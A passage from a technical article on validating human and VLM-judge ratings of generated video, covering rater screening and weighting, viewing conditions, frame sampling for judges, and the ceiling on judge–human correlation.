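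The corrected ratings still average 4.0, 4.0, 2.5 and 2.5. When everyone rates every clip, the biases add up to zero, so removing them can't change the clip means, although it usually narrows the confidence intervals. Bias removal changes the means only when people rate different clips, as online raters often do. Without it, a clip that happens to get several harsh raters would have an unfairly low MOS.

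### Weighting raters instead of rejecting them

Li and colleagues proposed estimating bias and erratic scoring together, with this model:

rating = clip quality + rater bias + rater inconsistency × random noise.

The noise is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A rater with an inconsistency of 0.3 stays close to the clip's quality plus a fixed bias, while one with an inconsistency of 1.5 wanders widely. The three quantities are all unknown, so the program estimates them in turn:

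1. Start with the plain MOS as each clip's quality, and calculate biases as in P.910.
2. Subtract quality and bias from every rating to get the part that neither explains.
3. Take the standard deviation of these leftovers for each rater as that rater's inconsistency.
4. Recalculate each clip's quality as a weighted average of the bias-corrected ratings, with weights of 1 / inconsistency².
5. Recalculate the biases and return to step 2 until the quality scores stop changing.

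In the example, the first round gives an inconsistency of 0.56 each for A and B, 0.35 for C and 1.37 for D. The weights are therefore 3.2 each for A and B, 8 for C and 0.53 for D. D stays in the panel but has less than 4% of the total weight, and the four quality scores now differ.

| Method | Clip 1 | Clip 2 | Clip 3 | Clip 4 | D's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 25% |
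| Bias removal only | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 25% |
| D rejected | 4.67 | 3.67 | 2.67 | 2.00 | 0% |
| Li and colleagues' method, one round | 4.52 | 3.66 | 2.59 | 2.23 | 3.6% |
| ZREC | 4.47 | 3.70 | 2.65 | 2.20 | 4.0% |

Four clips are far too few to run the method to the end. A's and B's ratings are identical after bias correction, so further rounds would treat both raters as perfectly consistent and end up ignoring C and D. Two raters are very unlikely to match exactly in a real test with dozens of clips.

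On 22 public datasets, the method produced narrower average confidence intervals than plain means, BT.500 rejection, or bias removal followed by rejection. It also improved agreement between laboratories. In VQEG's first television trial, four laboratories rated each of four sets of clips, giving 24 pairwise comparisons between laboratories. By my count of the published correlations, the weighted scores had the highest correlation, or tied for it, in 18.

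The advantage is largest for online raters. Netflix collected about 290 ratings for each of 1,859 clips, and Li and colleagues recalculated the scores from a random tenth of the data. Of the methods they compared, theirs gave scores closest to those it had given with the full data. This is evidence that the method is stable, but not that it is accurate, because the true quality of the clips is unknown. In the controlled laboratory data they examined, the competing methods gave almost the same results.

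Narrow intervals can also overstate certainty. When the researchers generated artificial ratings from their own model, intervals meant to contain the true quality 95% of the time did so 92% to 94% of the time on 21 of the 22 datasets, but only 68% on the other. A more cautious formula, based on how much raters disagree about each clip, raised the 68% to 87.5%. ITU has since added the weighting method, with the cautious formula, to BT.500 and recommends the method for online tests and tests across several laboratories. P.910 also includes the method.

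*ZREC*, by Zhu, Ak and colleagues, reaches a similar result without repeated rounds. For each clip, it converts ratings into z-scores, the number of standard deviations each rating lies above or below the clip's mean. A one-point difference from the mean therefore counts for less on clips where raters disagree more. A rater's bias is the average of their z-scores, and their inconsistency is the standard deviation of those scores. ZREC multiplies the bias by each clip's standard deviation, subtracts the result from the rating, and weights raters by 1 / inconsistency² as before.

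On the Netflix data, ZREC's intervals averaged 0.42 points wide, compared with 0.44 for the method of Li and colleagues. When Zhu and colleagues repeatedly recalculated scores from half the raters, 87.8% fell within ZREC's intervals and 88.9% within the other method's. ZREC is easier to run, but its slightly narrower intervals are not a reason to prefer it.

### Screening pair votes

Votes on pairs need a different check, because a vote for A or B can't be measured by its distance from a mean. In large tests, each person also sees only some of the pairs. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) devised a score for this situation in *Video Quality Assessment for Resolution Cross-Over in Live Sports*. Each of their 131 participants judged 55 pairs, and a program kept choosing the pairs that would add the most information.

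Suppose r people vote on a pair, with a votes for one clip and b for the other. The score multiplies two numbers:

- how clear the result is, |a − b| / r
- the share of voters who gave the same answer as this rater.

If raters split 8 to 2 on a pair, the clarity is 0.6. A rater on the majority side gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and one on the minority side gets 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. On a 5–5 split, both get zero. A rater's final score is the average over all pairs, weighted by r − 1, so a pair with a single vote doesn't count.

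To find a cut-off, Zhu and colleagues added ten artificial participants who voted at random. These scored well below the real participants, and the researchers set the limit at 0.3, which excluded two people. Other teams shouldn't copy that number, because the formula doesn't adjust for how evenly the votes split on each pair. A rater who saw only pairs that split 6–4, and sided with the majority every time, would score 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and fail. A comparison of several good generators will contain many close pairs, so the team should run its own random voters through the same pairs before choosing a limit.

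### Panels for generated video

Panel sizes for generated video range from well above ITU's minimum to far below it. In *Content-Rich AIGC Video Quality Assessment via Intricate Text Alignment and Motion-Aware Consistency* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025), 29 people rated each of 1,228 clips from generators such as Sora and Kling. The raters trained together on site with good, average and bad examples from outside the dataset, and took a five-minute break after every 15 minutes of rating. The researchers standardised each person's scores and then applied BT.500 screening.

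This is close to broadcast practice, although 29 people are more than ITU now advises for the rejection rule. The study's description also does not mention an eyesight check or how many raters screening removed.

Sun and colleagues also compared the panels behind earlier datasets. T2VQA-DB had 27 annotators, but FETV and T2V-CompBench had three each, and the comparison gives no number for VBench or EvalCrafter. With three raters and a standard deviation of 0.8, BT.500's formula gives a confidence interval of ±0.9 points. That is too narrow because, as Li and colleagues note, the multiplier should depend on the number of ratings instead of staying at 1.96. For three ratings it is 4.3, which widens the interval to ±2.0, or most of a five-point scale.

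Three raters can still be enough to compare generators over hundreds of clips, because much of the random variation in their ratings averages out. But three raters are too few to establish the quality of a single clip, which a team needs to know to test a judge clip by clip. They are also too few to represent the range of viewers' tastes, however many clips they rate.

Some projects in 2026 used small groups of specialists instead. *RAVEN-Eval*, for example, used five experts. Specialists may notice more faults, but they may also care about faults that most viewers would overlook.

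Teams that pay online annotators can add a qualification test and per-batch rejection. In the test, candidates rate clips with known answers before they start. For per-batch rejection, the team hides similar clips among the paid work and discards the whole batch if the annotator misses too many. Both controls catch careless people early, when replacing them is cheap. But the organisers set the answers, so an annotator who disagrees with their taste can fail. For hidden clips, teams should therefore ask questions whose answers nobody would dispute, such as whether a hand has seven fingers.

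*VideoScore2* averages human and machine grades. This may also correct some annotators' slips, but it moves the labels towards the machine's grades. A team testing a VLM judge should keep its validation labels free of machine corrections, because agreement between two models could otherwise be mistaken for agreement with people.

When an analyst removes raters, the ITU requires the results to include both the original and the adjusted mean scores, with their confidence intervals. This would suit papers on generated video too, because readers could see whether the ranking of generators depends on which raters were removed.

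### Carelessness or a minority taste

All these screening methods measure disagreement with the panel, so they can penalise an attentive viewer with unusual taste. If most people like glossy, saturated clips and one rater dislikes them, that rater looks erratic. A judge trained on the screened scores would then learn only the majority's preference.

Weighting raters is less drastic than rejecting them but has the same problem. Li and colleagues define inconsistency as the scatter of a rater's scores around the panel's, so a dissenter gets a low weight even if they would give exactly the same ratings tomorrow.

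Repeated clips can separate the two cases. BT.500 suggests repeating some clips from session to session to check that viewers are coherent. If a rater sees each clip twice, the size of that person's random noise is

noise variance = average of (first rating − second rating)² / 2.

In the four-rater example, D's leftovers had a variance of 1.875. Suppose D rated the clips 2, 5, 2 and 4 the first time and 4, 3, 4 and 2 the second time. Every rating moved by two points, so the noise variance is 2, and noise alone can explain D's disagreement with the panel. If the second ratings are instead 3, 5, 2 and 4, the noise variance is only 0.125, so D has a stable view that the others don't share.

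Jindal and colleagues had 20 participants rate 80 clips three times each. Two participants disagreed with the rest. The researchers kept the data from one, whose ratings were consistent across repetitions, and removed the other, who also contradicted their own earlier ratings. However, the team then combined the scores with Li and colleagues' method, which reduces the influence of any rater who departs from the panel, including the one they had kept. A team that wants to preserve minority tastes should report consistent dissenters separately, or at least check whether the ranking changes when their ratings get full weight.

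Participants in Jindal and colleagues' study watched every clip three times, which took 60 to 90 minutes. In a larger test, repeating perhaps one clip in ten would take much less time and still expose the most erratic raters. The two showings should be far apart, because people who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are.

A repeat test misses some kinds of error. A rater who gives every clip a 3 is perfectly repeatable, although the lack of variation makes the problem easy to spot. A rater who scores how well a clip follows the prompt when asked about picture quality will also be consistent, and the ratings alone can't show whether they misunderstood the question or simply have different tastes. The questionnaire or interview that P.910 provides for could. Poor colour vision can also look like a stable preference, and Jindal and colleagues, whose participants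 worked remotely, had no way to check for it.

None of these methods can detect a bias that the whole panel shares, either. In Li and colleagues' model, adding a point to every clip's quality and subtracting a point from every rater's bias leaves the predicted ratings unchanged, so the researchers require the average bias to be zero. If a team recruits only enthusiasts for AI video, who all rate clips a point too high, the analysis will show a consistent panel with no average bias. Only a second panel, recruited from a different group of people, could reveal the extra point.

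## Viewing conditions for people and for the judge

Raters can mark down a fault only if they can see it, and that depends on the screen, the room and how far away they sit. Broadcasters therefore set rules for all three. An automated judge also has viewing conditions, such as the number and size of the frames it receives, but each team chooses its own.

### What BT.500 fixes

ITU's BT.500 describes two viewing environments. Laboratory conditions are strict enough to expose small faults. The home environment imitates a living room but is slightly more demanding than a typical viewer's.

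| | Laboratory | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Peak screen brightness | 70–250 cd/m² | 70–500 cd/m² |
| Black level, as a share of peak brightness | At most 0.02 | At most 0.02 |
| Room light | Low | 200 lux falling on the screen |
| Wall behind the screen | Daylight white (D65), at about 0.15 of peak brightness | No value given |

Room light matters because the screen reflects some of it. Lux measures how much light falls on a surface, and candelas per square metre (cd/m²) measure how much it gives off. On a screen with a peak of 100 cd/m², black must be no brighter than 2 cd/m². If the screen scatters back 2% of the 200 lux falling on it, the reflection adds 200 × 0.02 / π, or about 1.3 cd/m², to every part of the picture. That is most of the 2 cd/m² limit, and viewers start to miss details and faults in the shadows. To reduce stray light, ITU asks for dark, matt surfaces in the rest of the room.

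Colours on many screens look different from the side, so the rule on viewing angle requires viewers to sit close enough to the centre line not to notice a change.

The display must not add or hide faults. Testers who use consumer televisions have to switch off all picture processing, and ITU is especially firm about motion processing. A television that inserts its own frames between the real ones could hide a generator's stutter, or add warping that raters would blame on the generator. ITU also prefers testers to dim an LCD screen by turning down its backlight. Dimming it by scaling down the video signal leaves fewer brightness steps, so a smooth sky may break into bands.

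### When a fine artifact becomes too small to see

BT.500 gives viewing distance in picture heights, because a large screen far away can fill as much of a viewer's vision as a small one nearby. Testers can use either the distance viewers prefer, which researchers have found by experiment, or the "design" distance, at which one pixel covers one arc-minute (a sixtieth of a degree) at the eye. The design distance is 4.8 picture heights for 720 lines, 3.2 for 1,080 lines and 1.6 for 2,160 lines (4K).

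The angle that a detail covers is

angle in arc-minutes ≈ 3,438 × size / distance.

Suppose a generated clip with 1,080 lines shows a knitted jumper, and a pattern of light and dark stripes, each two pixels wide, shimmers across it. On a 24-inch widescreen monitor, the picture is about 30 cm high, so each stripe is 0.55 mm wide. From 60 cm away, a stripe covers 3.2 arc-minutes and is easy to see. At 1.9 m, or 6.4 picture heights, it covers one arc-minute. Under ITU's rule, the stripes merge into plain grey beyond that distance. On a phone with a picture 6.5 cm high, held 40 cm from the eyes, each stripe already covers only about one arc-minute.

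Many people can see finer detail than the rule assumes. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, moved a screen towards and away from 18 people and found an average limit of 94 pixels per degree for black-and-white patterns. One arc-minute per pixel corresponds to only 60. At 94, the stripes would remain visible up to about 3 m. According to their model, a 1,080-line picture must be at least six picture heights away before 95% of viewers can't make out its pixels. For the two-pixel stripes, the distance is twelve heights, or 3.6 m. These figures apply to strong contrast, and a faint shimmer would disappear at a shorter distance.

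The size of the video on the screen matters as much as the viewing distance. If a web page shrinks the clip to half its height, the stripes disappear at half the distance. Two raters sitting equally far from identical monitors can therefore see different faults if one watches full-screen and the other in a small window.

### How much the setting matters

A laboratory that follows all these rules is expensive. *The Influence of Subjects and Environment on Audiovisual Subjective Tests* (Pinson, Janowski and colleagues, 2012) investigated how much the setting matters. Six laboratories in four countries ran the same test in ten settings, including a sound-isolation chamber, two cafeterias, a hallway and a sunny patio. The screens ranged from a 42-inch professional display to a 7-inch tablet. In each setting, viewers watched the same 60 ten-second clips (ten originals and 50 compressed versions)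 and graded sound and picture together on the five-point ACR scale.

The researchers then correlated the mean scores from every pair of settings. Among the six panels with at least 24 people, the correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99. One panel had only nine people because its cafeteria closed unexpectedly, and its correlations with the other panels were between 0.93 and 0.96. The number of viewers mattered more than lighting, background noise, wall colour or screen calibration.

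Public places made ratings noisier. It took about 22 people in a public place to distinguish as many pairs of clips as 15 could in a laboratory. Pinson and colleagues extrapolated from this to recommend 24 viewers for a laboratory and 35 for a public place, which P.910 now sets as minimums.

The ranking of the clips was more stable than their scores. The panel that used the tablet scored the clips 0.47 points higher on average than a panel that used a 19-inch monitor in a dark laboratory, but the two sets of scores correlated strongly. The panels consisted of different people, so the tablet may not be the whole cause. A team that releases a generator only if it scores above 3.5 should still keep viewing conditions fixed, while a team that only ranks generators has more freedom to vary them.

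This study is weak evidence about viewing distance, because all the viewers were close enough to see individual pixels. Pinson and colleagues list distances of about three to six picture heights, but the pictures had only 480 lines, for which ITU's design distance is seven heights. With 1,080 lines, six heights would have been almost twice the design distance.

In *Impact of Mobile Devices and Usage Location on Perceived Multimedia Quality*, Catellier, Pinson and colleagues (2012) tested the effect of the screen more directly by showing people the same clips on five mobile devices and a broadcast-quality television. Resolution, viewing distance and screen size all affected the ratings, but ratings from a laboratory and a simulated living room were statistically equivalent. A team that can control only a few viewing conditions should prioritize the screen and viewing distance over the room.

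Online raters choose their own screens, rooms and chairs. Naderi and Cutler (2022), in *A crowdsourcing approach to video quality assessment*, built a version of P.910 that checks these conditions remotely, alongside the usual screening of eyesight and attention:

- **Brightness and room light.** Raters count faint circles and triangles on sixteen grey squares. If they get the number wrong, the program asks them to adjust the screen or the lighting.
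- **Distance.** Raters compare three pairs of images, in which one image of each pair is slightly blurred. The first blur is visible mostly to people who sit too close, the second to people at the requested distance of 1.5 screen heights, and the third even to people who sit too far away.
- **Playback.** The program downloads every clip before playing it full-screen. Before this change, playback ran more than 15% too long in about a quarter of submissions, and afterwards it did so in about 5%.

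Naderi and Cutler tested the system on two of VQEG's high-definition television datasets, each of which 24 laboratory viewers had already rated. They repeated the test on the first dataset five times, on separate days and with different raters. The correlations with the laboratory scores for individual clips were between 0.92 and 0.96. On the second dataset, the correlation was 0.97. As in the international study, the scores themselves agreed less well. On the first dataset, the typical gap between online and laboratory scores was 0.62 points, which fell to 0.31 after a straight-line correction.

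Ratings from people who passed the distance check correlated with laboratory scores at 0.93, compared with 0.83 for those who failed it. Distance may not explain all of that gap, because people who answer the check carelessly probably rate carelessly too. In a separate comparison, the full test correlated with laboratory scores at 0.95, compared with 0.91 for a version without the calibration and brightness steps.

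Even in the full test, 16% of clips received scores significantly different from the laboratory's. Half of these clips were compressed to the low rates of 1.0 and 1.2 megabits per second. Naderi and Cutler suspect that screen size is the reason, since the laboratory used 40-inch screens and most online raters had screens of 11 to 24 inches.

Pinson and colleagues tested only compression faults, and Naderi and Cutler tested compression and transmission faults. Neither study included a hand with six fingers, a face that changes between shots, an object that vanishes behind another, or an event that contradicts the prompt. Viewers can probably see large errors like these on a phone in a cafeteria, but whether they notice shimmering fabric or garbled small lettering depends on screen size and viewing distance. A team can check this by having the same people rate fifty generated clips on both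 a phone and a monitor, with half the people starting on each device.

### What the judge receives

People usually watch a whole clip, while a VLM judge often receives only a few still images from it. In *CodingVBench* (Zhu, Zhu et al., 2026), for example, annotators watched full videos, but the judges received eight frames, each no more than 448 pixels on the longest side.

Shrinking the frames has much the same effect as moving a viewer further away. *VAR-Q* (2026), a paper on reducing the memory that generators need, resized frames to a height of 360 pixels before a VLM judge graded them. If a clip with 1,080 lines were resized this way, every three-by-three block of pixels would become one pixel. The two-pixel stripes on the jumper would be lost, and instructing the judge to look carefully at the fabric would not recover them.

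The same developers saved the frames as JPEG images, which can add blocks and smears. A judge may then mark down a clip for damage that happened after generation, just as raters may blame the generator for a television's processing. The developers took twelve frames from every clip, so frames were about 0.42 seconds apart in a 5-second clip and 2.5 seconds apart in a 30-second clip. A judge that works well on short clips may therefore miss much more in long ones.

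Some teams vary the sampling according to the question. The judge in *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark with sixteen dimensions, receives:

- 32 frames from the whole clip for composition, colour and the match with the prompt
- 16 frames from the whole clip for whether people, objects and scenes stay the same
- about 12 frames, every fifth one from roughly the first two seconds, for flicker, smooth motion, physics and human bodies.

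The developers argue that faults in motion and physics are easiest to see at the start of an action. But a glass can hit the floor in the fourth second, and those twelve frames would not show how it landed. The human raters in the same study had to watch for at least ten seconds, long enough to see each clip in full.

A judge's instructions can also lead it to overlook faults. *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether generators can solve visual problems. Its instructions list lighting flicker and faint compression damage among the minor faults the judge should ignore. That makes sense for a maze puzzle, but the same judge would be a poor choice for measuring flicker, even if it received every frame.

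Two further settings, the sampling temperature and the model version, have no close equivalent in a viewing room. Temperature controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words. *WorldJen* leaves it at the default of 1.0, so the same clip can get different scores on different runs. A provider may also update a model without changing its name, so scores from March and June may come from different judges. *WorldJen* names the exact version it used, a preview of Gemini 3 Flash.

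### How much the judge's conditions matter

He and colleagues measured how several of these choices affect agreement with people. In *VGI-Bench*, a generator receives a picture and a task, such as driving a toy car through a maze without crossing a wall. The main judge, Gemini 3 Flash, grades the resulting clip in stages:

1. It receives two frames per second from the whole clip and grades progress towards the goal as 0, 0.5 or 1.
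2. It checks the clip against a list of rules, using four frames per second in overlapping windows of ten frames.
3. It names any moments that need a closer look, and the program samples those again at eight frames per second.
4. A final call, without images, merges the comments and counts how often the clip broke each rule.

Each rule scores 1 / (x + 1), where x is the number of times the clip broke it. The clip's final score is the average of all the rule scores, multiplied by the progress grade.

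For comparison, four annotators ranked clips in groups of three, with two annotators per group. The researchers discarded pairs on which the two annotators contradicted each other and pairs that made the rankings circular. They kept more than 1,100 pairs.

| Judge | Pairs on which it matched people |
|---|---|
| Full method with Gemini 3 Flash | 73.2% |
| Without the adaptive frame rate (step 3) | 69.5% |
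| Without the ten-frame focus window | 68.3% |
| Full method with GPT-5-mini | 64.3% |
| Full method with Qwen3.6-Plus | 59.1% |
| Full method with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.9% |

With 1,100 independent pairs, each percentage would have a margin of error of nearly three points, so the two sampling features probably help, but only modestly. Changing the model made a bigger difference, of 9 to 25 points. The four models were in a similar price range, so a team that replaced one with another to save a little money could end up with a judge no better than guessing. The comparison may overstate Gemini's advantage if the researchers refined their instructions while using it, because another model might do better with different wording.

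Other teams have found smaller effects. *Residual Guidance for Real-Time Interactive Video Generation* (2026) used three models to judge whether videos followed a prompt that changed partway through. The models agreed with one another on 91% to 93% of videos, and with a human annotator on 84% or 85% of a set of 200. A yes-or-no question about the prompt is probably easier than counting broken rules in a maze, and two of the three models came from the same family.

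*KeyFrame-Compass* (2026), a benchmark for videos built around supplied frames, ran its judge at eight, four and two frames per second. The average scores and the conclusions hardly changed. This suggests that the choice among these rates has little effect on the ranking of generators, but it does not show that two frames per second are enough to catch brief faults. The scores would be just as stable if the judge missed those faults at all three rates.

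A higher frame rate helps only if the model can use the extra frames. *Time Blindness* (2025) tested people and models on words and shapes that appear only through changes between frames. Three participants got 95% right at 20 frames per second, 59% at 10, 13% at 5 and none at 1. Four vision-language models of the time, including GPT-4o, got none right at any frame rate. Newer models may do better, but a team should test its own judge with a few clips whose only fault is in the motion.

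### A flicker that eight frames miss

Suppose a five-second clip at 24 frames per second flickers for two frames. The flicker lasts a twelfth of a second, long enough for most viewers to notice if it is strong. The judge receives eight evenly spaced frames, including the first and the last.

The clip has 120 frames. If we number them from 0 to 119, the judge receives frames 0, 17, 34, 51, 68, 85, 102 and 119. A two-frame flicker can start at any of 119 positions, from frame 0 to frame 118. Each of the six sampled frames in the middle falls inside the flicker for two of these positions. Frame 34, for example, catches a flicker that starts at frame 33 or 34. The first and last frames catch one position each. The total is 6 × 2 + 2 = 14, so if every position is equally likely, the chance is

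14 / 119 ≈ 12%.

The judge therefore has no evidence of the flicker about seven times out of eight. The same count gives the chance of this at other sampling rates.

| Frames the judge receives | Gap between them | Chance of including the flicker |
|---|---|---|
| 8, including first and last | 17 frames | 12% |
| 10 (2 per second) | 12 frames | 16% |
| 20 (4 per second) | 6 frames | 33% |
| 40 (8 per second) | 3 frames | 66% |
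| 60 (12 per second) | 2 frames | 100% |

*VGI-Bench* checks more closely, at eight frames per second, only if something looked suspicious at four. Even at eight, it would miss a third of such flickers.

The judge may not report the flicker even when a frame shows it. With eight frames, at most one can show it, and a single darker image could look like a change in the lighting.

Running the judge again on the same frames can't reveal what the sampling missed. *KeyFrame-Compass* ran its judge five times on identical inputs, which measures only how much the answers vary by chance. Shifting the sampled frames slightly on each run would cover more of the clip with the same amount of computation. For flicker, a simple program that compares every frame with the next may be a better choice than a VLM judge.

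### What to record

When people and a judge disagree about a clip, a team can show raters the same frames that the judge received, at the same size and with the same instructions. If the raters then agree with the judge, the missing frames or pixels probably caused the disagreement. If they still disagree, the model or its reading of the instructions is the likelier cause. The team can do this only if it recorded the viewing conditions for both the raters and the judge. ITU already asks testers to report the screen's size, make and model, and the table extends that practice to the judge.

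| What to record | For raters | For the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Video file | Format, and any compression before viewing | Image format and compression quality of the frames |
| Picture size | Screen size, make, model and resolution; full-screen or window; distance in picture heights | Width and height after resizing, including any resizing by the provider |
| Light and processing | Screen brightness, room light, and whether motion processing was off | Any cropping, sharpening or colour conversion |
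| Time | Playback speed, stalls, replays, and whether raters had to watch to the end | Number and exact positions of the frames, and the part of the clip they cover |
| Sound | On or off, speakers or headphones | Whether the model received the audio |
| Instructions | Exact questions and training examples, and whether raters could read the video's prompt | Full instructions, including any faults to ignore, and whether they contained the video's prompt |
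| Sources of variation | Order of clips, and each rater's individual answers | Temperature, number of runs, and every raw answer |
| Who or what judged | Panel, screening results and dates | Exact model version and dates |

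## How closely any judge can agree with human scores

Even if a judge knew exactly how good every clip looked to viewers on average, its scores wouldn't correlate at 1.0 with a panel's, because a panel is only a sample of viewers. If every possible viewer rated a clip, the average might be 3.4, while the 24 people in the laboratory averaged 3.6. The judge would answer 3.4 and appear to be wrong by 0.2 points. A team therefore needs to know the highest correlation a judge could reach with its human scores before it can say whether 0.75 is good or bad.

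### The error floor and the correlation ceiling

Two engineers at the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences, Pieper and Voran (2026), in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements*, derived limits on both error and correlation. They assume that each clip has a true quality, and that the average rating would settle on it if enough people voted. The argument has four steps:

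1. People's ratings of a clip scatter around its true quality. Call the variance of that scatter, averaged over all the clips, V.
2. Averaging n independent ratings divides the variance by n, so the expected squared difference between a clip's MOS and its true quality is V / n.
3. A perfect judge gives each clip its true quality as a score, so its expected squared error against the MOS is also V / n. No other judge can expect to do better, because nothing in a clip predicts the chance deviations of one panel.
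4. These deviations are unrelated to quality, so the variance of the MOS across clips is the variance of true quality plus V / n.

The two limits follow:

smallest expected squared error = V / n

highest Pearson correlation = √((variance of MOS − V / n) / variance of MOS)

The fraction under the root is the share of the variation in MOS that comes from real differences between clips. If half of the variation were noise, the ceiling would be √0.5, or about 0.71.

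VQEG's trial with high-definition television clips collected 24 ratings per clip. The variance of the mean opinion score (MOS) across clips was 1.33, and the variance of the individual votes on a clip averaged 0.51. The smallest expected squared error is therefore 0.51 / 24 = 0.021, so even a perfect judge would have a root-mean-square error of about 0.15 points. Its correlation with the MOS would be about √((1.33 − 0.021) / 1.33), or 0.99. Rating noise alone would not lower a judge's correlation to 0.85.

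Both limits are expected values, so a judge may occasionally beat them by luck. A judge that beats them consistently has probably seen the test clips in training, since a trained judge can memorise the noise in its training scores. A judge could also beat the correlation limit without having seen the clips, because V includes rater bias. That bias can't lower a correlation if the same panel rates every clip, so the calculated limit is slightly too low. Pieper and Voran leave a matching limit for Spearman correlation to future work.

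### Similar clips lower the ceiling

If only three people had rated each television clip, V / n would rise to 0.17 and the ceiling would fall to about 0.94. The ceiling would still be high because the clips ranged from very bad to excellent, and their true quality had a variance of about 1.31.

Now suppose the clips come from several current generators and are much more alike, with a variance in true quality of only 0.1 (a standard deviation of about 0.3 points). With three votes per clip, the ceiling is √(0.1 / (0.1 + 0.17)), or about 0.61. The table gives the ceilings for other panel sizes, assuming V stays at 0.51.

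| Votes per clip | Error floor, in points | Ceiling for the television clips | Ceiling for similar clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| 24 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

A panel large enough for a mix of old and new generators can therefore be far too small for a set of current ones. When the clips are similar, raising the ceiling on agreement to 0.9 takes 22 votes per clip.

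A real judge loses more than the ceiling does, because its own errors also matter more when the clips are alike. If those errors are unrelated to the panel's, then

measured correlation = correlation with true quality × ceiling.

A judge that correlates at 0.80 with the true quality of the television clips would correlate with three-vote averages at 0.80 × 0.94, or about 0.75. If it makes errors of the same size on the similar clips, its correlation with true quality drops to 0.35, and its measured correlation drops to 0.35 × 0.61, or about 0.21. Extra votes could raise the measured correlation to 0.35, but only a better judge could raise it further.

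Errors measured in points can mislead in the opposite direction, by making a useless judge look good. On the similar clips with three votes each, a judge that gave every clip the average score would have a typical error of 0.52 points, while a perfect judge would have 0.41. A small error on similar clips is therefore weak evidence that a judge works.

### Reading a published correlation against its ceiling

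The fraction under the square root has long been called *reliability*, and some studies publish it. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) used it for ratings of how safe streets look in photographs. With an average of 7.4 ratings per image, the ceiling on correlation was 0.737. The model's correlation was 0.262, about 35% of that ceiling, so rater noise explained a minor part of the shortfall.

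For generated video, *MSBench* reports the reliability of its five-rater averages on each dimension. The square root of each reliability is the ceiling on any judge's correlation with those averages, and it can be compared with the benchmark's own correlation with human scores on individual videos.

| Dimension | Reliability | Ceiling | Automated score's correlation | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
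| Requested transitions between shots | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 93% |
| Camera control | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 72% |
| Aesthetics | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 60% |
| Background consistency | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 53% |
| Physical plausibility | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 32% |

Raters agreed least about aesthetics, where personal taste matters most, which explains some of the low correlation there. They agreed about physical plausibility well enough to allow a correlation of 0.89, but the automated score reached only 0.28, so disagreement among raters can't account for the gap. The automated score for transitions is already close to the highest correlation these ratings allow.

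### When a dataset publishes only averages

Calculating the ceiling requires the vote variance, which many datasets leave out. Pieper and Voran offer a model of voting to fill the gap. On a five-point scale, it treats each rating as 1 plus the number of heads in four tosses of a weighted coin, where the chance of heads is (Y − 1) / 4 for a clip of true quality Y. For a clip of quality 3 the coin is fair, so a rating of 3 is the most likely, and ratings of 1 and 5 each occur one time in sixteen. The variance of the votes is

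(Y − 1)(5 − Y) / 4.

This is 1 in the middle of the scale and 0 at either end, where everyone must agree for the average to be 1 or 5. If M is the average MOS in the dataset, the estimate of V is

V ≈ n / (4n − 1) × ((M − 1)(5 − M) − variance of MOS).

For VQEG's television clips, M was 3.10, which gives V ≈ 0.67 instead of the observed 0.51. Using 0.67 changes the limits only slightly, raising the error floor from 0.15 to 0.17 and leaving the ceiling at 0.99.

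Pieper and Voran checked the model on 18 tests that did publish vote variances. It overestimated the variance in 17 of them, perhaps because people save the grades 1 and 5 for extreme cases. The error floors, which ranged from 0.12 to 0.51 points, were still off by only 0.02 on average and 0.05 at most. The correlation ceilings were too low by 0.006 on average, with a largest error of 0.021. Simply assuming the 18-test average of V = 0.64 everywhere was about as accurate on average, but its largest errors were 0.09 points for the floor and 0.05 for the ceiling.

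The two methods give noticeably different ceilings when there are few votes. For a speech dataset with four votes per recording and no published variances, the coin model gives a ceiling of 0.85 and the fixed value gives 0.89.

The evidence for generated video is indirect. Fourteen of the 18 tests were of speech and only two were of video, and all 18 measured overall quality and covered the full scale. The model would also underestimate the variance for a clip that divides viewers. If half of them give it a 1 and half give it a 5, the vote variance is 4, but the model's maximum is 1. On a set with many such clips, the estimated ceiling would be too high. Publishing the individual ratings lets researchers calculate the variance directly.

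### The ceiling for pair votes

Pair comparisons need a different calculation. Suppose each rater picks the better clip with probability q, independently of the others. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

rate of agreement = q² + (1 − q)².

In *WorldJen*, where people had to choose one clip of each pair, the average agreement between raters was 66.9%. Solving q² + (1 − q)² = 0.669 gives

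q = (1 + √(2 × 0.669 − 1)) / 2 ≈ 0.79.

A perfect judge always picks the better clip, so it matches a single vote whenever the voter was right, which is 79% of the time. This is higher than the 66.9% agreement between two raters because only the voter can make errors.

This calculation assumes that raters vote independently, are equally reliable, and find every pair equally hard. The last assumption is the least realistic. If about a third of the pairs (33.8%) were so clear that everyone agreed, and votes on the rest were coin tosses, raters would again agree on 66.9% of pairs (33.8% + 66.2% / 2). But a perfect judge would also match only half the votes on the coin-toss pairs, so its ceiling would be 66.9% too. Real tests lie between these cases, so the ceiling here is between 67% and 79%, depending on the mix of easy and hard pairs.

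The mix of pairs also determines whether adding voters raises the agreement a perfect judge can reach. If all pairs were equally hard, a perfect judge would match the majority of three voters 89% of the time and the majority of seven 96% of the time. On coin-toss pairs, the majority is as random as a single vote, however many people vote.

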